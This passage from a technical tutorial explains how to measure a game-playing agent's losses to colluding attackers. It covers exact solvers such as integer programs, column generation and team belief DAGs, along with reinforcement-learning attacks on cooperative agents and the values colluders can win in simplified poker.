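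Reports should also give separate results for each coalition size, because the largest coalition doesn't always gain the most per member. *Learning to Contest* (2026) tested cooperative agents in groups of six against defectors trained to exploit them. A lone defector had the greatest advantage, with a free-riding ratio of 1.13–1.60. With two or more defectors, the ratio fell towards 1.0, because less cooperation remained to exploit.

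In large games, testers usually have only estimates, and they should state whether each one could be too high or too low. The loss to a trained attack is only a lower bound on the agent's worst loss. If the tester underestimates the unavoidable loss and subtracts that figure, the excess loss may look larger than it is. The tester can safely use the unavoidable loss against attackers who can talk privately throughout the game instead, because it is never lower than the true figure. If the agent loses more than that to the attack, it definitely has a weakness that a better strategy would fix.

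For an agent that always plays heads in the three-penny game, against attackers who normally toss separate coins, a complete report could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Coalition tested | Both attackers; no other players |
| Communication | Shared plan before play; no messages during it |
| Attackers' aim | To maximise their total winnings, split evenly |
| Agent's loss in normal play | 1/4 |
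| Agent's loss to one attacker, while the other tosses a coin | 1/2 |
| Agent's loss to the pair | 1 |
| Unavoidable loss to the pair | 1/2 |
| Excess loss to the pair | 1/2 |
| Pair's average gain over normal play | 3/8 per member |
| Accuracy | Exact |

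## Computing the team's best attack in games small enough to solve

To calculate an agent's excess loss exactly, a tester needs to know the most that a team can win from the frozen agent and the least that any agent could lose to the same team. Programs can compute both for small card and dice games. They solve some games with over a million histories in seconds, while others with a few thousand are much harder, because the difficulty depends mostly on how much each attacker knows that its partners don't.

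### The best attack on a frozen agent

A frozen agent is effectively part of the rules, like the shuffle of the cards. If it plays $\sigma_A$, the team best response is the pair of plans that achieves

$$\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2} u(\pi_1,\pi_2,\sigma_A).$$

A lone attacker can solve this problem by working backwards from the end of the game and picking the best action at each information set. This works because a player with perfect recall remembers its own moves, so its strategy doesn't affect the relative odds of the histories within an information set. With two attackers, those odds depend on the partner's plan. Attacker 2 can't interpret attacker 1's move without knowing attacker 1's plan, and attacker 1's best plan depends on how attacker 2 will respond. Working backwards therefore fails, because the team acts like one player who forgets.

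*Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) gives a short proof that the problem is NP-hard, using a game with no opponent. Chance picks a logical clause, such as "$x$ or not $y$", and shows it to attacker 1, who names one of its variables. Attacker 2 hears only the name and answers "true" or "false". The team wins if that answer makes the clause true. Attacker 2's plan is therefore a truth value for each variable, and attacker 1 should name a variable whose value satisfies the clause, if there is one. The team's best winning rate is the largest share of the clauses that any assignment of truth values can satisfy.

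Suppose the clauses are "$x$ or $y$", "$x$ or not $y$", "not $x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$". Every choice of truth values satisfies exactly three of them, so the team wins three times in four. If attacker 1 could pass on the whole clause, the team would win every time. For long lists of three-variable clauses, finding the largest share that can be satisfied at once is a standard NP-hard problem, and so is estimating that share to within a small fixed error. Freezing the agent can't remove this difficulty, since the game has no agent.

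In practice, testers can give the problem to an integer-programming solver. Farina and colleagues' 2018 paper describes one way to do this. A sequence is a list of one player's own moves, along with the situations in which the player made them. Let $r_1(q_1)$ and $r_2(q_2)$ be the probabilities that each attacker's strategy assigns to the sequences $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $U(q_1,q_2)$ be the team's payoff from the endings where the attackers play those sequences, weighted by the probabilities of the chance events and of the frozen agent's moves. The team's total payoff contains products of $r_1$ and $r_2$, which a linear solver can't handle. Farina and colleagues avoid the products by allowing $r_1$ to be only 0 or 1 and adding a variable $w(q_1)$ for each of attacker 1's sequences:

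$$\max \sum_{q_1} w(q_1) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w(q_1)\le \sum_{q_2}U(q_1,q_2)\,r_2(q_2),\qquad w(q_1)\le M\,r_1(q_1).$$

Further constraints ensure that $r_1$ and $r_2$ describe legal strategies. The tester adds a constant to all payoffs so that none is negative, then sets $M$ to the largest payoff. If attacker 1 doesn't play $q_1$, the last constraint forces $w(q_1)$ to zero. Otherwise $w(q_1)$ can rise to what the team earns from that sequence.

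Only one attacker needs yes-or-no variables, whereas an earlier formulation by Celli and Gatti needed one for every way the game could end. In three-player Kuhn poker with 12 card ranks, this reduces the number from 17,160 to 97. If the solver runs out of time, it still reports the best attack it has found and an upper limit on what any attack could win, which gives the tester a range instead of an exact answer.

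### Column generation

The unavoidable loss is harder to compute because the agent can now choose its strategy too. Column generation, which Celli and Gatti first applied to this problem in 2018, builds the team's shared random plan (its TMECor strategy) from one joint plan at a time:

1. Start with a few joint plans, each fixing what every attacker does in every situation.
2. Use a linear program to find the best mixture of these plans against an agent that can choose any strategy. The same program also gives the agent's best strategy against the plans on the list.
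3. Freeze the agent at that strategy and compute the team best response.
4. If the response wins more than the mixture guarantees, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

In the three-penny game, starting with the plan "both heads", this takes two rounds:

| Plans on the list | Agent's best strategy | Mixture guarantees | Team best response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | Always tails | 0 | 1, with both tails |
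| Both heads; both tails | Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The true value lies between the last two columns, so a tester who stops early still knows how large the error could be. The list can't grow forever because there are finitely many joint plans. Some optimal mixture uses no more plans than the agent has sequences.

*Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) made the method about a thousand times faster on games that earlier programs could solve. Each of its plans fixes one attacker's moves but lets the other randomise, so it can replace many ordinary plans. The improved method also starts the list with plans from a quick round of self-play, and stops when the best new plan would improve the team's result by less than $10^{-6}$. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form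 Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) uses a similar mixture of fixed and randomised strategies in a method that also handles four or more players.

The best attacks are often simple. In 12-rank Kuhn poker with the opponent acting first, Farina and colleagues found that the team can guarantee 0.0470 with one of these partly randomised plans, 0.0655 with two, and 0.0664 with no limit on the number. In three-rank Leduc with the opponent acting last, three plans, few enough for real colluders to memorise, guarantee 0.282 out of a possible 0.293.

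Some games avoid the NP-hardness because they are "triangle-free", which lets a linear program solve them in polynomial time. The definition considers two situations that attacker 1 could face after the same moves of its own, and two such situations for attacker 2. A situation of one attacker is linked to a situation of the other if both can occur in the same play of the game. The game is triangle-free if no such group of four situations contains a chain of three links. Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bidding for prizes, is triangle-free. Poker isn't, because when one attacker can hold a 1 or a 2 and the other a 3 or a 4, all four combinations are possible.

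### Fictitious team-play

Farina and colleagues' 2018 method, fictitious team-play, replaces the linear program with repeated play. In each round, the team computes its best response to the average of the agent's past strategies, and then the agent computes its best response to the average of the team's past plans. Both averages approach optimal play.

The proof relies on an equivalent two-player game. The team first secretly picks a complete plan for attacker 1, and attacker 2 then plays knowing that plan. Since attacker 1's moves are fixed, attacker 2 makes all the team's remaining decisions, and it forgets nothing. Writing out this game would require a separate branch for every possible plan, but the algorithm only needs to store the plans it has used, at most one per round.

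Convergence can be slow. In the three-penny game, the team's average after two rounds can be the optimal half-and-half mixture, but the third round adds another "both heads" or "both tails", which unbalances it. In three-rank Leduc, the program took a minute to get within 5% of the payoff range and over an hour and a half to get within 1%, and it hadn't reached 0.5% after a day. The payoffs in that game span 21 chips, so a 1% error is 0.21 chips, about as much as the colluders can win per hand.

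Column generation was much faster than fictitious team-play in the 2021 comparison. In 12-rank Kuhn poker with the opponent acting last, column generation found the exact solution in 17 seconds, while fictitious team-play took 4 hours and 42 minutes to get within 50% of the optimal value.

### The team belief DAG

The team belief DAG turns the forgetful team into a player who never forgets. A DAG (directed acyclic graph) is a network of arrows with no loops. Carminati and colleagues' 2026 paper on team games describes the method using an imaginary coordinator for the attackers. The coordinator can't see their private cards, but gives them instructions for every card they might hold.

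A belief is a set of histories that the coordinator can't tell apart. Two histories of the same length are linked if some attacker's information set contains both histories or continuations of both, so the attacker may have to act, now or later, without knowing which happened. These links connect all the histories in a belief, directly or through other members of the set.

At each belief, the coordinator issues a prescription, which gives one action for each information set that overlaps the belief. The prescription rules out some histories. If the links no longer connect all the remaining histories, those histories split into smaller beliefs, and the coordinator observes which one contains the true history.

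The earlier signalling game is small enough to work through by hand. Attacker 1 sees a random bit and makes a public announcement. The partner then guesses the bit, and the agent guesses next without hearing the partner's guess. The team wins 1 if only the partner is right, and loses 1 otherwise.

After chance moves, the two histories are "bit 0" and "bit 1". The partner may later hear the same announcement in either case, so the histories are linked and form one belief. The coordinator has four possible prescriptions:

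| Prescription for attacker 1 | Partner's resulting beliefs | Team's best result if the agent always believes the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Two beliefs, each with one possible bit | −1 |
| Lie | Two beliefs, each with one possible bit | +1 |
| Always say 0 | One belief with both bits possible | 0 |
| Always say 1 | One belief with both bits possible | 0 |

Lying wins every time, as before, because the partner can reverse the lie. If attacker 1 always says 0, the partner learns nothing. The partner should then guess 1, because the agent will guess 0 and the team can win only if the bit is 1.

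Once the tester has built the attackers' graph, a single backward pass through it gives the team's exact best response to any frozen agent, just as it would for a lone attacker. This pass produces the last column. The hard part is now the size of the graph.

The construction also merges repeated beliefs. The history "bit 0, announcement 0, partner guesses 0" can arise whether the coordinator tells attacker 1 to tell the truth or to always say 0. Nothing later in the game depends on the instruction, so the graph needs only one copy. This cuts the copies of histories that follow the partner's guess from 16 in a tree to eight in the graph. The savings are much larger in poker. For a five-rank Leduc game with about 99,000 histories, the attackers' graph has about 855,000 nodes, compared with 1.8 billion in a tree.

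To solve for both sides, the program builds one graph for the attackers and one for the agent, and runs counterfactual regret minimisation on them. Each round has three steps:

1. Working forwards, calculate how likely each side's current strategy is to reach each belief. If several arrows lead to a belief, add their probabilities.
2. Working backwards, calculate what each prescription would have earned against the other side's current strategy.
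3. At each belief, increase the probability of the prescriptions that would have done better.

After $T$ rounds, the average strategies are close to optimal, with an error of order

$$|\mathcal H|\sqrt{\frac{k\log b}{T}},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of histories, $b$ is the largest number of actions at any decision, and $k$ measures how much the attackers know that their partners don't. To use the result, the attackers don't need a real coordinator, only a complete plan drawn before the game.

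### How large the graph can get

Carminati and colleagues prove that a team's graph has at most

$$|\mathcal H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

arrows. To find $k$, take a group of histories that the attackers' common knowledge can't separate. For each history, list the most recent information set that each attacker has passed through, and then count the different information sets across the whole group. The largest such count is $k$, which the paper calls the information complexity. In a poker game with public betting, it is at most the number of attackers times the number of private hands each could hold.

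Each of these $k$ information sets contributes a factor of $b+1$, because a plan either picks one of up to $b$ actions there or never reaches it. The extra factor of $b+1$ accounts for the arrows that lead to the next beliefs. The signalling game has 31 histories and two actions per decision, and $k$ is 3 because attacker 1 has two information sets and the partner has one after a given announcement. The bound is therefore $31\times 3^4 = 2{,}511$ arrows, although the actual graph has only 64.

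If the players remember all their own actions and when they took them, the program can split every decision into a series of two-way choices. The work per round then grows roughly with $3^k|\mathcal H|$, regardless of the number of actions. For two colluders in Texas hold'em, who can each hold 1,326 different private hands, $k$ can reach 2,652, so the method is impractical without major simplification. If the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture, is true, every algorithm for the general problem needs time that grows exponentially with $k$ in the worst case.

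The problem becomes harder still if the agent's side is also a team, such as a pair of bridge partners:

| Attackers' opponent | Attackers share a random plan (TMECor) | Attackers randomise separately (TME) |
|---|---|---|
| One player with perfect recall | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Another team | $\Delta_2^P$-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

These results are about whether the team's value reaches a given threshold, with a small margin for error. $\Delta_2^P$ contains the problems that an ordinary program could solve in polynomial time if it could consult a machine that instantly solves NP-complete problems. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains those where a program with the same help could check a correct "yes" answer in polynomial time, given a suitable hint. Checking a strategy against an opposing team is harder because it requires computing that team's best response, which is itself NP-hard.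 Carminati and colleagues show that the results for two teams hold even with a fixed number of players and no chance events.

### Benchmarks

Carminati and colleagues compared the graph method with a refined version of the 2021 column generation program. They used a 64-core AMD EPYC 7282 processor and allowed each program up to four threads, 60 GB of memory and six hours. The graph method's solver used only one thread. In each of these games, two colluders play against an opponent who acts last:

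| Game | Histories | $k$ | Graph setup | Graph solving time | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 66 s | 4.7 s | 0.23 s |
| Kuhn, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | – | 0.84 s |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 bet per round | 12,688 | 6 | 0.49 s | 0.02 s | 25 s |
| Leduc, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 16 s | 1.2 s | 7 min 23 s |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 18 s | 11 s | Over 6 hours |
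| Liar's dice, 4-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 63 s | 23 s | 3 h 19 min |

The solving times are for reaching an exploitability below one thousandth of the payoff range, with each side treated as a single player. With a tolerance ten times stricter, the graph method took 25 seconds on the largest Leduc game, and column generation took 1.4 seconds on 12-rank Kuhn. Column generation also needed at most seven seconds of setup. These solving times come from Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper, so the table doesn't reflect any later improvements in column generation.

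The two methods are sensitive to different features of a game. One is sensitive to $3^k$, which is only 81 in the large Leduc game, because that game has two card ranks despite its 1.3 million histories. In 12-rank Kuhn, $3^k$ is about 282 billion. Column generation is sensitive to the number of sequences, because its integer program needs a yes-or-no variable for each sequence of one attacker. That attacker has fewer than 100 sequences in 12-rank Kuhn and about 123,000 in the large Leduc game.

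### Choosing a method

The tester should start by working out $k$. In the benchmarks that compared both methods, the graph method was at least as fast as column generation in every game with $k$ up to 10, even including setup time. Column generation was faster in every game with $k$ of 12 or more. These results come from a few small games, so a tester with a borderline case should try both.

| Problem | Method |
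|---|---|
| Frozen agent, $k$ up to about 10 | Build the attackers' graph and work backwards once |
| Frozen agent, larger $k$ | Integer program |
| Unavoidable loss, $k$ up to about 10 | Team belief DAG with counterfactual regret minimisation |
| Unavoidable loss, larger $k$ but few sequences | Column generation |
| Triangle-free game | Linear program |
| Attackers who can talk privately throughout | Ordinary two-player solver |

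The graph method also requires that players always know how many moves have taken place, or the program can't group histories by length. The game must be zero-sum between the two sides as well. If it isn't, the program will still run, but its average strategies may not form a Nash equilibrium.

If both $k$ and the number of sequences are too large, the tester can stop column generation or fictitious team-play early and report lower and upper bounds on the team's value. The lower bound is the payoff the team's current mixture earns against a best-responding agent. The upper bound is the payoff a team best response earns against the agent's current strategy, or the solver's upper bound on that payoff if the solver can't finish the calculation.

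### Checks that expose a wrong answer

A tester should always compute both ends of this range, because the result of playing the two current strategies against each other can be badly misleading. In four-rank Leduc with the opponent acting last, Farina and colleagues' 2018 program produced average strategies under which the colluders lost 0.022 chips per hand, which makes collusion look unprofitable from those seats. But the same team strategy lost 0.190 against a best-responding opponent, so the program was still far from a solution. Carminati and colleagues later solved a game with the same deck and betting limits and found that the colluders can guarantee a profit of 0.107.

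The tolerance also needs converting into the game's units. One thousandth of a 21-chip range is 0.021 chips. In a Leduc game with five ranks and one suit, the colluders' value is −0.019, so a solution at that tolerance can't show whether they win or lose.

Programming errors often give attackers information they shouldn't have. The tester can catch this by running each attacker as a separate program that receives only its own observations and its part of the plan. The team's average winnings over many games should match the computed value. For a frozen agent, the team best response must win at least as much as the best attack by either member alone, and no more than a single player who sees everything both attackers see. An ordinary two-player solver can compute that upper limit quickly.

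Bugs can also make an attack too weak. Some programs improve one attacker's plan at a time until neither attacker can gain by changing only their own plan. In the three-penny game, such a program could get stuck with both attackers playing tails against an agent that always plays heads. In very small games, the tester can try every joint plan and compare the best one with the solver's answer.

Before using a solver on a new game, the tester should run it on games with known values. With a shared plan, the team's value is 1/2 in the three-penny game and 0 in the signalling game. In Kuhn poker, when two colluders play against an opponent who acts last, the team's value is 0.000 with three ranks and −0.042 with four.

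## Training a team of attackers when the game is too large to solve

The exact methods need a complete description of the game, which nobody can write out for a football simulation or a StarCraft battle. In games this large, a tester can train the attackers with reinforcement learning instead. The attackers play against the frozen agent many thousands of times and gradually shift towards the moves that hurt it.

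### The basic recipe

1. Freeze the agent, and any players outside the coalition.
2. Give all the attackers the same reward, either the agent's loss or the coalition's total profit.
3. Train the attackers together.
4. Stop training and measure the agent's average loss over new games.

Freezing the agent turns the attack into a purely cooperative problem. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove that if everyone else's strategy is fixed, the attackers' joint strategy alone determines how the game evolves. Testers can therefore use any algorithm that trains programs to cooperate.

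Most of these algorithms let the attackers share information during training but not afterwards. In poker, for example, a "critic" network that estimates how well the team is doing may receive both attackers' cards as input. The tester removes the critic before the final measurement, and each attacker then acts only on what it can observe itself.

The choice of algorithm can limit which attacks the search finds. QMIX, a popular algorithm, estimates the value of each attacker's actions separately and combines the estimates into a team total. This total never falls when one attacker's estimate rises, so the attackers can maximise it by each picking the action with their own highest estimate. Suppose the agent in the three-penny game tosses a fair coin, so the attackers earn 1/2 if their two pennies match and nothing otherwise. If QMIX rates heads at least as highly as tails for attacker 1,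 it must also rate heads–tails at least as highly as tails–tails, although their true values are 0 and 1/2. QMIX therefore can't represent the payoffs correctly, though it may still find a good plan in this game.

### Why separate learners miss joint plans

An attacker who learns alone treats its partner as part of the environment. If the agent always plays heads, an attacker who tries heads wins only when its partner also plays heads. If the partner does that only 1% of the time, the attacker has little reason to keep playing heads. The problem gets worse with more attackers and more actions.

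Attackers that learn separately have a different problem when the opponent adapts, as it does when a tester estimates the unavoidable loss. In *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Celli, Bongo and colleagues (2019) tested learning algorithms on the three-penny game with a prize of 100. The attackers can guarantee 50 with a shared plan and 25 without one. Neural fictitious self-play reached about 25, even when the attackers split their winnings equally. With soft actor-critic, another standard method, both attackers repeatedly chose one side for a while and then both switched to the other, so an opponent who noticed the current side could stop them from winning anything.

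Celli and colleagues fixed this with a shared random signal. Before each game, their program draws a number and shows it to both attackers. The number has no meaning at first, but both attackers' strategies depend on it, so they can learn to go left together on one number and right together on the other. The attackers' winnings rose to nearly 50. They had to share the part of the network that interprets the signal, or they might have learned different meanings for it.

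The number of possible signals matters too. In a second version of the game, one side was worth 100 and the other 50. The attackers do best by choosing the smaller prize two-thirds of the time, which guarantees them 33.3 on average. Two equally likely signals can't produce those odds, but with three, the attackers learned to choose the smaller prize on two of them and the larger on the third. In three-player Leduc poker, the signal helped less, because the attackers could already coordinate by watching each other's bets.

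In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies*, Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021) let the program learn the signal's probabilities as well. The attackers first play an easier version of the game in which they can see each other's moves and private information, and the program records what they do. It then deletes the extra information from the records and trains the attackers to reproduce their joint behaviour using only their own observations and the signal. An equilibrium of the easier game gives an optimal shared plan if the attackers always see the same things in the original game, apart from each other's moves. This is not guaranteed if they hold private cards.

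In one experiment, two guards had three moves to reach one of four sites, and an opponent then attacked a site without seeing where they were. The defence succeeded only if both guards were at that site. For each signal they received, the guards learned to both go to the same site, which stops one attack in four. If they chose sites separately, they could stop at most one in sixteen. In the coordination games, neural fictitious self-play, QMIX and an earlier method with signals all fell short of the known optimum.

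One definite plan is always enough against a frozen agent, so a signal only helps with training. It lets the attackers develop several joint plans at once, and the tester can then keep the one that wins most. The tester should measure that plan again on new games, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually an overestimate.

### Populations of attackers

*Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) adapts column generation to large games by replacing the exact best response with one trained by reinforcement learning. Each side keeps a population of trained joint strategies. The program plays these strategies against each other to fill in a payoff table, finds the table's equilibrium, trains a new joint response for each side, and adds both to the populations.

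A variant called mix-and-match also pairs attackers from different training rounds. Ten trained pairs give 100 possible combinations, and testing them requires only some extra games. In small versions of Kuhn poker and liar's dice, the variant needed fewer training rounds, but evaluating all the combinations made it slower overall. In Google Research Football, where training takes far longer than evaluation, mix-and-match did best. Both versions beat ordinary self-play.

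Team-PSRO also estimates exploitability, but McAleer and colleagues point out that the estimate is only a lower bound, because the trained responses may be weaker than the best ones. Testers therefore don't get the reliable upper and lower limits on the unavoidable loss that exact best responses provide. The agent's strategy looks safer than it is when the team's trained response is weak, and testing the team's plan against a weak agent response makes the plan look too strong.

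Team-PSRO can also stop too early because it trains one network for all the attackers on a team. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* illustrates this with a team version of rock-paper-scissors. The team plays scissors if its first member chooses $b$, rock if both members choose $a$, and paper if the first chooses $a$ and the second chooses $b$. Suppose both members follow one shared strategy that picks $a$ with probability $x$. Against an opponent that always plays rock, they win with probability $x(1-x)$ and lose with probability $1-x$, so they average

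$$x(1-x)-(1-x)=-(1-x)^2.$$

The average payoff to two attackers who share a network is never positive in this game, so a tester who used a shared network would find no weakness in an opponent that two separately controlled attackers can beat every time. In another small game, Team-PSRO stopped with an exploitability of about 2.95, while a version with separate networks got below 0.000001.

That version trains the team members one after another, so each can adjust to the changes the others have just made. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) uses a similar method. In theory, no update makes the team worse, but the team may still get stuck. This can happen in the three-penny game when both attackers play tails against an agent that always plays heads. A tester should therefore start the search from several strategies.

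### Attackers who play and attackers who tamper

An attacker who plays the game can hurt the agent only through legal moves. Other attackers tamper with the agent by changing what it sees or overriding its actions. Tampering can reveal how fragile an agent is, but it doesn't measure what colluding players could achieve.

Peng and colleagues studied attackers that join a game as neutral bystanders. Most of their tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which a separate program controls each unit and gets information only about that unit's surroundings. The victims were well-trained programs fighting the game's built-in AI or trying to destroy a set of enemy units. The attackers controlled extra units that belonged to neither side. Two other tests used a driving simulator, where the attackers were other cars.

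The attackers had no access to the victims' networks, observations or rewards. They saw their own surroundings and learned at the end of each game whether the victims had failed. This was very little feedback for a long battle, so the researchers trained another network to estimate how much each moment contributed to the final result. They then used QMIX to train the attackers to maximise these estimates.

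| Task | Victims' success rate without attack | With trained neutral attackers |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Eight marines against eight | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Highway driving | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Intersection | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The losses are large, but the table doesn't separate the effect of the attackers' skill from the disruption that extra units or cars would cause anyway. The distinction matters because Peng and colleagues found that making just one member of a cooperating team act at random can greatly increase the team's failures.

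The researchers tried several defences. On one StarCraft map, they retrained the victims against three fixed attackers. The victims' win rate under attack rose from 0 to 0.80, but their win rate without an attack fell from 0.95 to 0.35. In the one-marine game, an existing defence called PATROL kept the win rate under attack at 0.82. The rate dropped to 0.38 after the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them. Testers should retrain the attackers whenever they change the agent, because a defence may only work against the attack it was trained on.

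*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also uses StarCraft battles, but its attacker overrides the actions of units on the victims' own team rather than acting as a player. It uses the team's learned value function to choose the most damaging action. The attack first hits one randomly chosen unit, then predicts which teammates will change their behaviour most in response and overrides their actions for the next three steps. A separate network predicts when an attack will do the most damage.

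The researchers compared this attack with random interference and with an earlier method, EGA, whose attackers each target a single unit. They also trained new teams under the Wolfpack attack and called this defence WALL. The table shows average win rates over six maps, with five training runs for each map.

| How the team was trained | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
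| Against random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| Against EGA | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Against Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL did best against all three attacks without winning less in normal play. But the comparison between Wolfpack and EGA isn't quite equal, because each attack could interfere in the same number of time steps but Wolfpack can override several units in one step. On the eight-marine map, it can override up to ten actions in four steps, while an attack on one unit at a time can override four. Coordination still seems to matter, because Lee and colleagues found that on two maps Wolfpack did more damage than a version that struck at random times and chose the same number of follow-up targets at random.

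Other attackers tamper with observations. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) adds small errors to what each member of a team sees, so that the members disagree about where things are. The attacker needs to see the team's observations, but not its networks, actions or rewards, and as few as 1,000 time steps can be enough to prepare the attack. The paper compares these attacks with random noise and with attackers who have full access to the team's networks, across 22 tasks. In simulated predator-prey chases, *SAJA* (2025) first alters what the predators see and then what they do.

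### What a failed search means

A trained attack gives only a lower bound on what the agent can lose, so a search that finds nothing may mean only that the training failed. In the study of neutral attackers, attackers trained with the new reward estimates cut the victims' win rate on the eight-marine map by about 80%, while those trained on a traditional reward cut it by only 20%. A tester who had tried only the traditional reward would have greatly underestimated the danger.

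Repeated runs help, but they can't rule out an attack. If each run has a one-in-four chance of finding a weakness, ten runs will all miss it about 6% of the time. If all the runs share a flaw, such as a network that can't represent the winning plan, more runs won't help.

### Controls

A large loss to a trained pair doesn't prove that the attackers needed to coordinate. To find out, the tester can compare several versions of the attack:

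| Attackers | What the agent's loss shows |
|---|---|
| All play normally | How much the agent loses without an attack |
| All move at random | Damage from disruption alone |
| One trained, partner plays normally | Damage from a lone attacker |
| One trained, partner moves at random | Whether a lone attacker only needs some disruption |
| Trained separately, then paired | Damage that doesn't require joint training |
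| Trained together | Damage from the full joint attack |

The first row matters because cooperative agents can fail without any attacker. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) searches for starting positions in which teammates' networks give very different estimates of the team's future reward. In most of the paper's tests, these positions led to more failures than those chosen by standard methods. A tester should therefore use the same starting positions in every row.

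The lone attacker and the pair should also get the same number of training games and the same amount of tuning. Otherwise, the pair may win more only because it trained for longer. Even with equal budgets, the comparison may favour the lone attacker, since a pair has many more plans to search. The tester can continue both searches until neither improves, and start at least one of the pair's runs from the best lone attack. The pair will then do at least as well as the lone attacker, if the tester keeps the best strategy found.

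Single runs can be misleading. Lee and colleagues tested one earlier defence on the map with mixed teams of ten. Under the Wolfpack attack, the defended teams won 47% of their battles on average, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across five runs. A tester should report every run, because the strongest attack gives the best lower bound on the agent's exposure and the spread shows how reliably the method finds attacks.

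Finally, the tester should check the training program on a small game with a known answer. Against an agent that always plays heads in the three-penny game, a trained pair should win 1 per round. A small version of Leduc poker is a harder check because the attackers have private cards, but an exact solver can still compute their best attack on the frozen agent. If the trained attackers win only half as much as the solver's attack would, the tester has little reason to trust the program when it finds no successful attack in a larger game.

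A search that succeeds in a small game may still fail in a large one, so the tester can also plant a weakness in a copy of the agent that plays the large game. For example, the copy could give up whenever two attackers make a particular pair of moves in the same turn. If the search misses this weakness, it could easily miss a natural one of the same kind.

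## Poker: what colluders can win

Two poker players who secretly split their winnings can make moves that would be foolish for either alone, such as folding a winning hand or raising with a worthless one. In simplified versions of poker, solvers can compute exactly how much the pair earns. Much of that amount depends on where the colluders sit, so a tester has to separate the effect of seating from that of collusion.

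### Four ways to collude

The most direct method is for colluders to tell each other their cards. In Texas hold'em, each player makes the best five-card hand from two private cards and five shared ones. Suppose a colluder has two hearts, and two of the first four shared cards are also hearts. A fifth heart would make a flush, which usually wins. The colluder can't see 46 cards, nine of them hearts, so the chance that the last shared card is a heart is 19.6%. If the partner reveals two hearts, the chance drops to 7 in 44, or 15.9%. If the partner has none, it rises to 9 in 44, or 20.5%. When a call costs 20 chips and the pot already holds 90, the colluder needs an 18.2% chance to break even, so calling is worthwhile if the partner has no hearts but not if the partner has two.

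Colluders can also squeeze a player who sits between them. One raises, the agent calls, and the other raises again, so the agent must either put in more chips or fold and lose those it has already bet. Everybody can see the raises, so the colluders only need to agree beforehand to re-raise each other. The squeeze is risky because the agent may have the best hand, but it is much safer if the colluders know each other's cards.

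Partners may avoid betting against each other, which players call soft play. Once the agent has folded, bets between partners who pool their winnings only move chips within the partnership, so soft play takes nothing extra from the agent. Soft play matters more in tournaments, where players who run out of chips are eliminated and prizes depend on who lasts longest.

Finally, one partner can deliberately lose chips to the other, for example by betting with a weak hand and folding to a raise. This doesn't change the pair's total either, but it works as a side payment, and in a tournament it can rescue a partner who is nearly out of chips.

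| Method | Communication during play | Agreement before play |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing cards | Needed, privately or through coded bets | Not enough without a code |
| Squeezing a player between raises | Helpful | Enough |
| Soft play | Not needed | Enough |
| Transferring chips | Not needed, though it helps to make the loss look natural | Enough |

### Solved values

Carminati and colleagues computed what colluders can guarantee with a shared plan but no private messages during play. Their values therefore cover squeezes and coded bets, but not partners who can see each other's cards. These are the results for players 1 and 2 as a team against player 3, who acts last:

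| Game | Team's value, in chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 ranks | 0.000 |
| Kuhn, 4 ranks | −0.042 |
| Kuhn, 6 ranks | −0.024 |
| Kuhn, 12 ranks | −0.014 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 3 suits, 1 bet per round | 0.215 |
| Leduc, 4 ranks, 3 suits, 1 bet per round | 0.107 |
| Leduc, 5 ranks, 3 suits, 1 bet per round | 0.024 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 3 suits, up to 2 bets per round | 0.516 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 3 suits, up to 5 bets per round | 0.953 |

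In Leduc, each player has one private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. A private card that matches the shared one beats any that doesn't, so a team wins if either member has the match. This probably helps explain why colluders do better in Leduc than in Kuhn.

Raising the limit from two bets per round to five nearly doubles the team's value. Squeezing may be part of the reason, since it needs repeated raises. But a higher limit also magnifies every other advantage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from squeezing.

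Adding colluders doesn't always make the team profitable. In four-player Kuhn with five ranks, players 1, 2 and 3 together lose 0.030 per hand to player 4. In four-player Leduc with three ranks, three suits and one bet per round, players 3 and 4 collude but lose 0.147 to players 1 and 2, who are also colluding.

### How much of the Kuhn result is due to the seats

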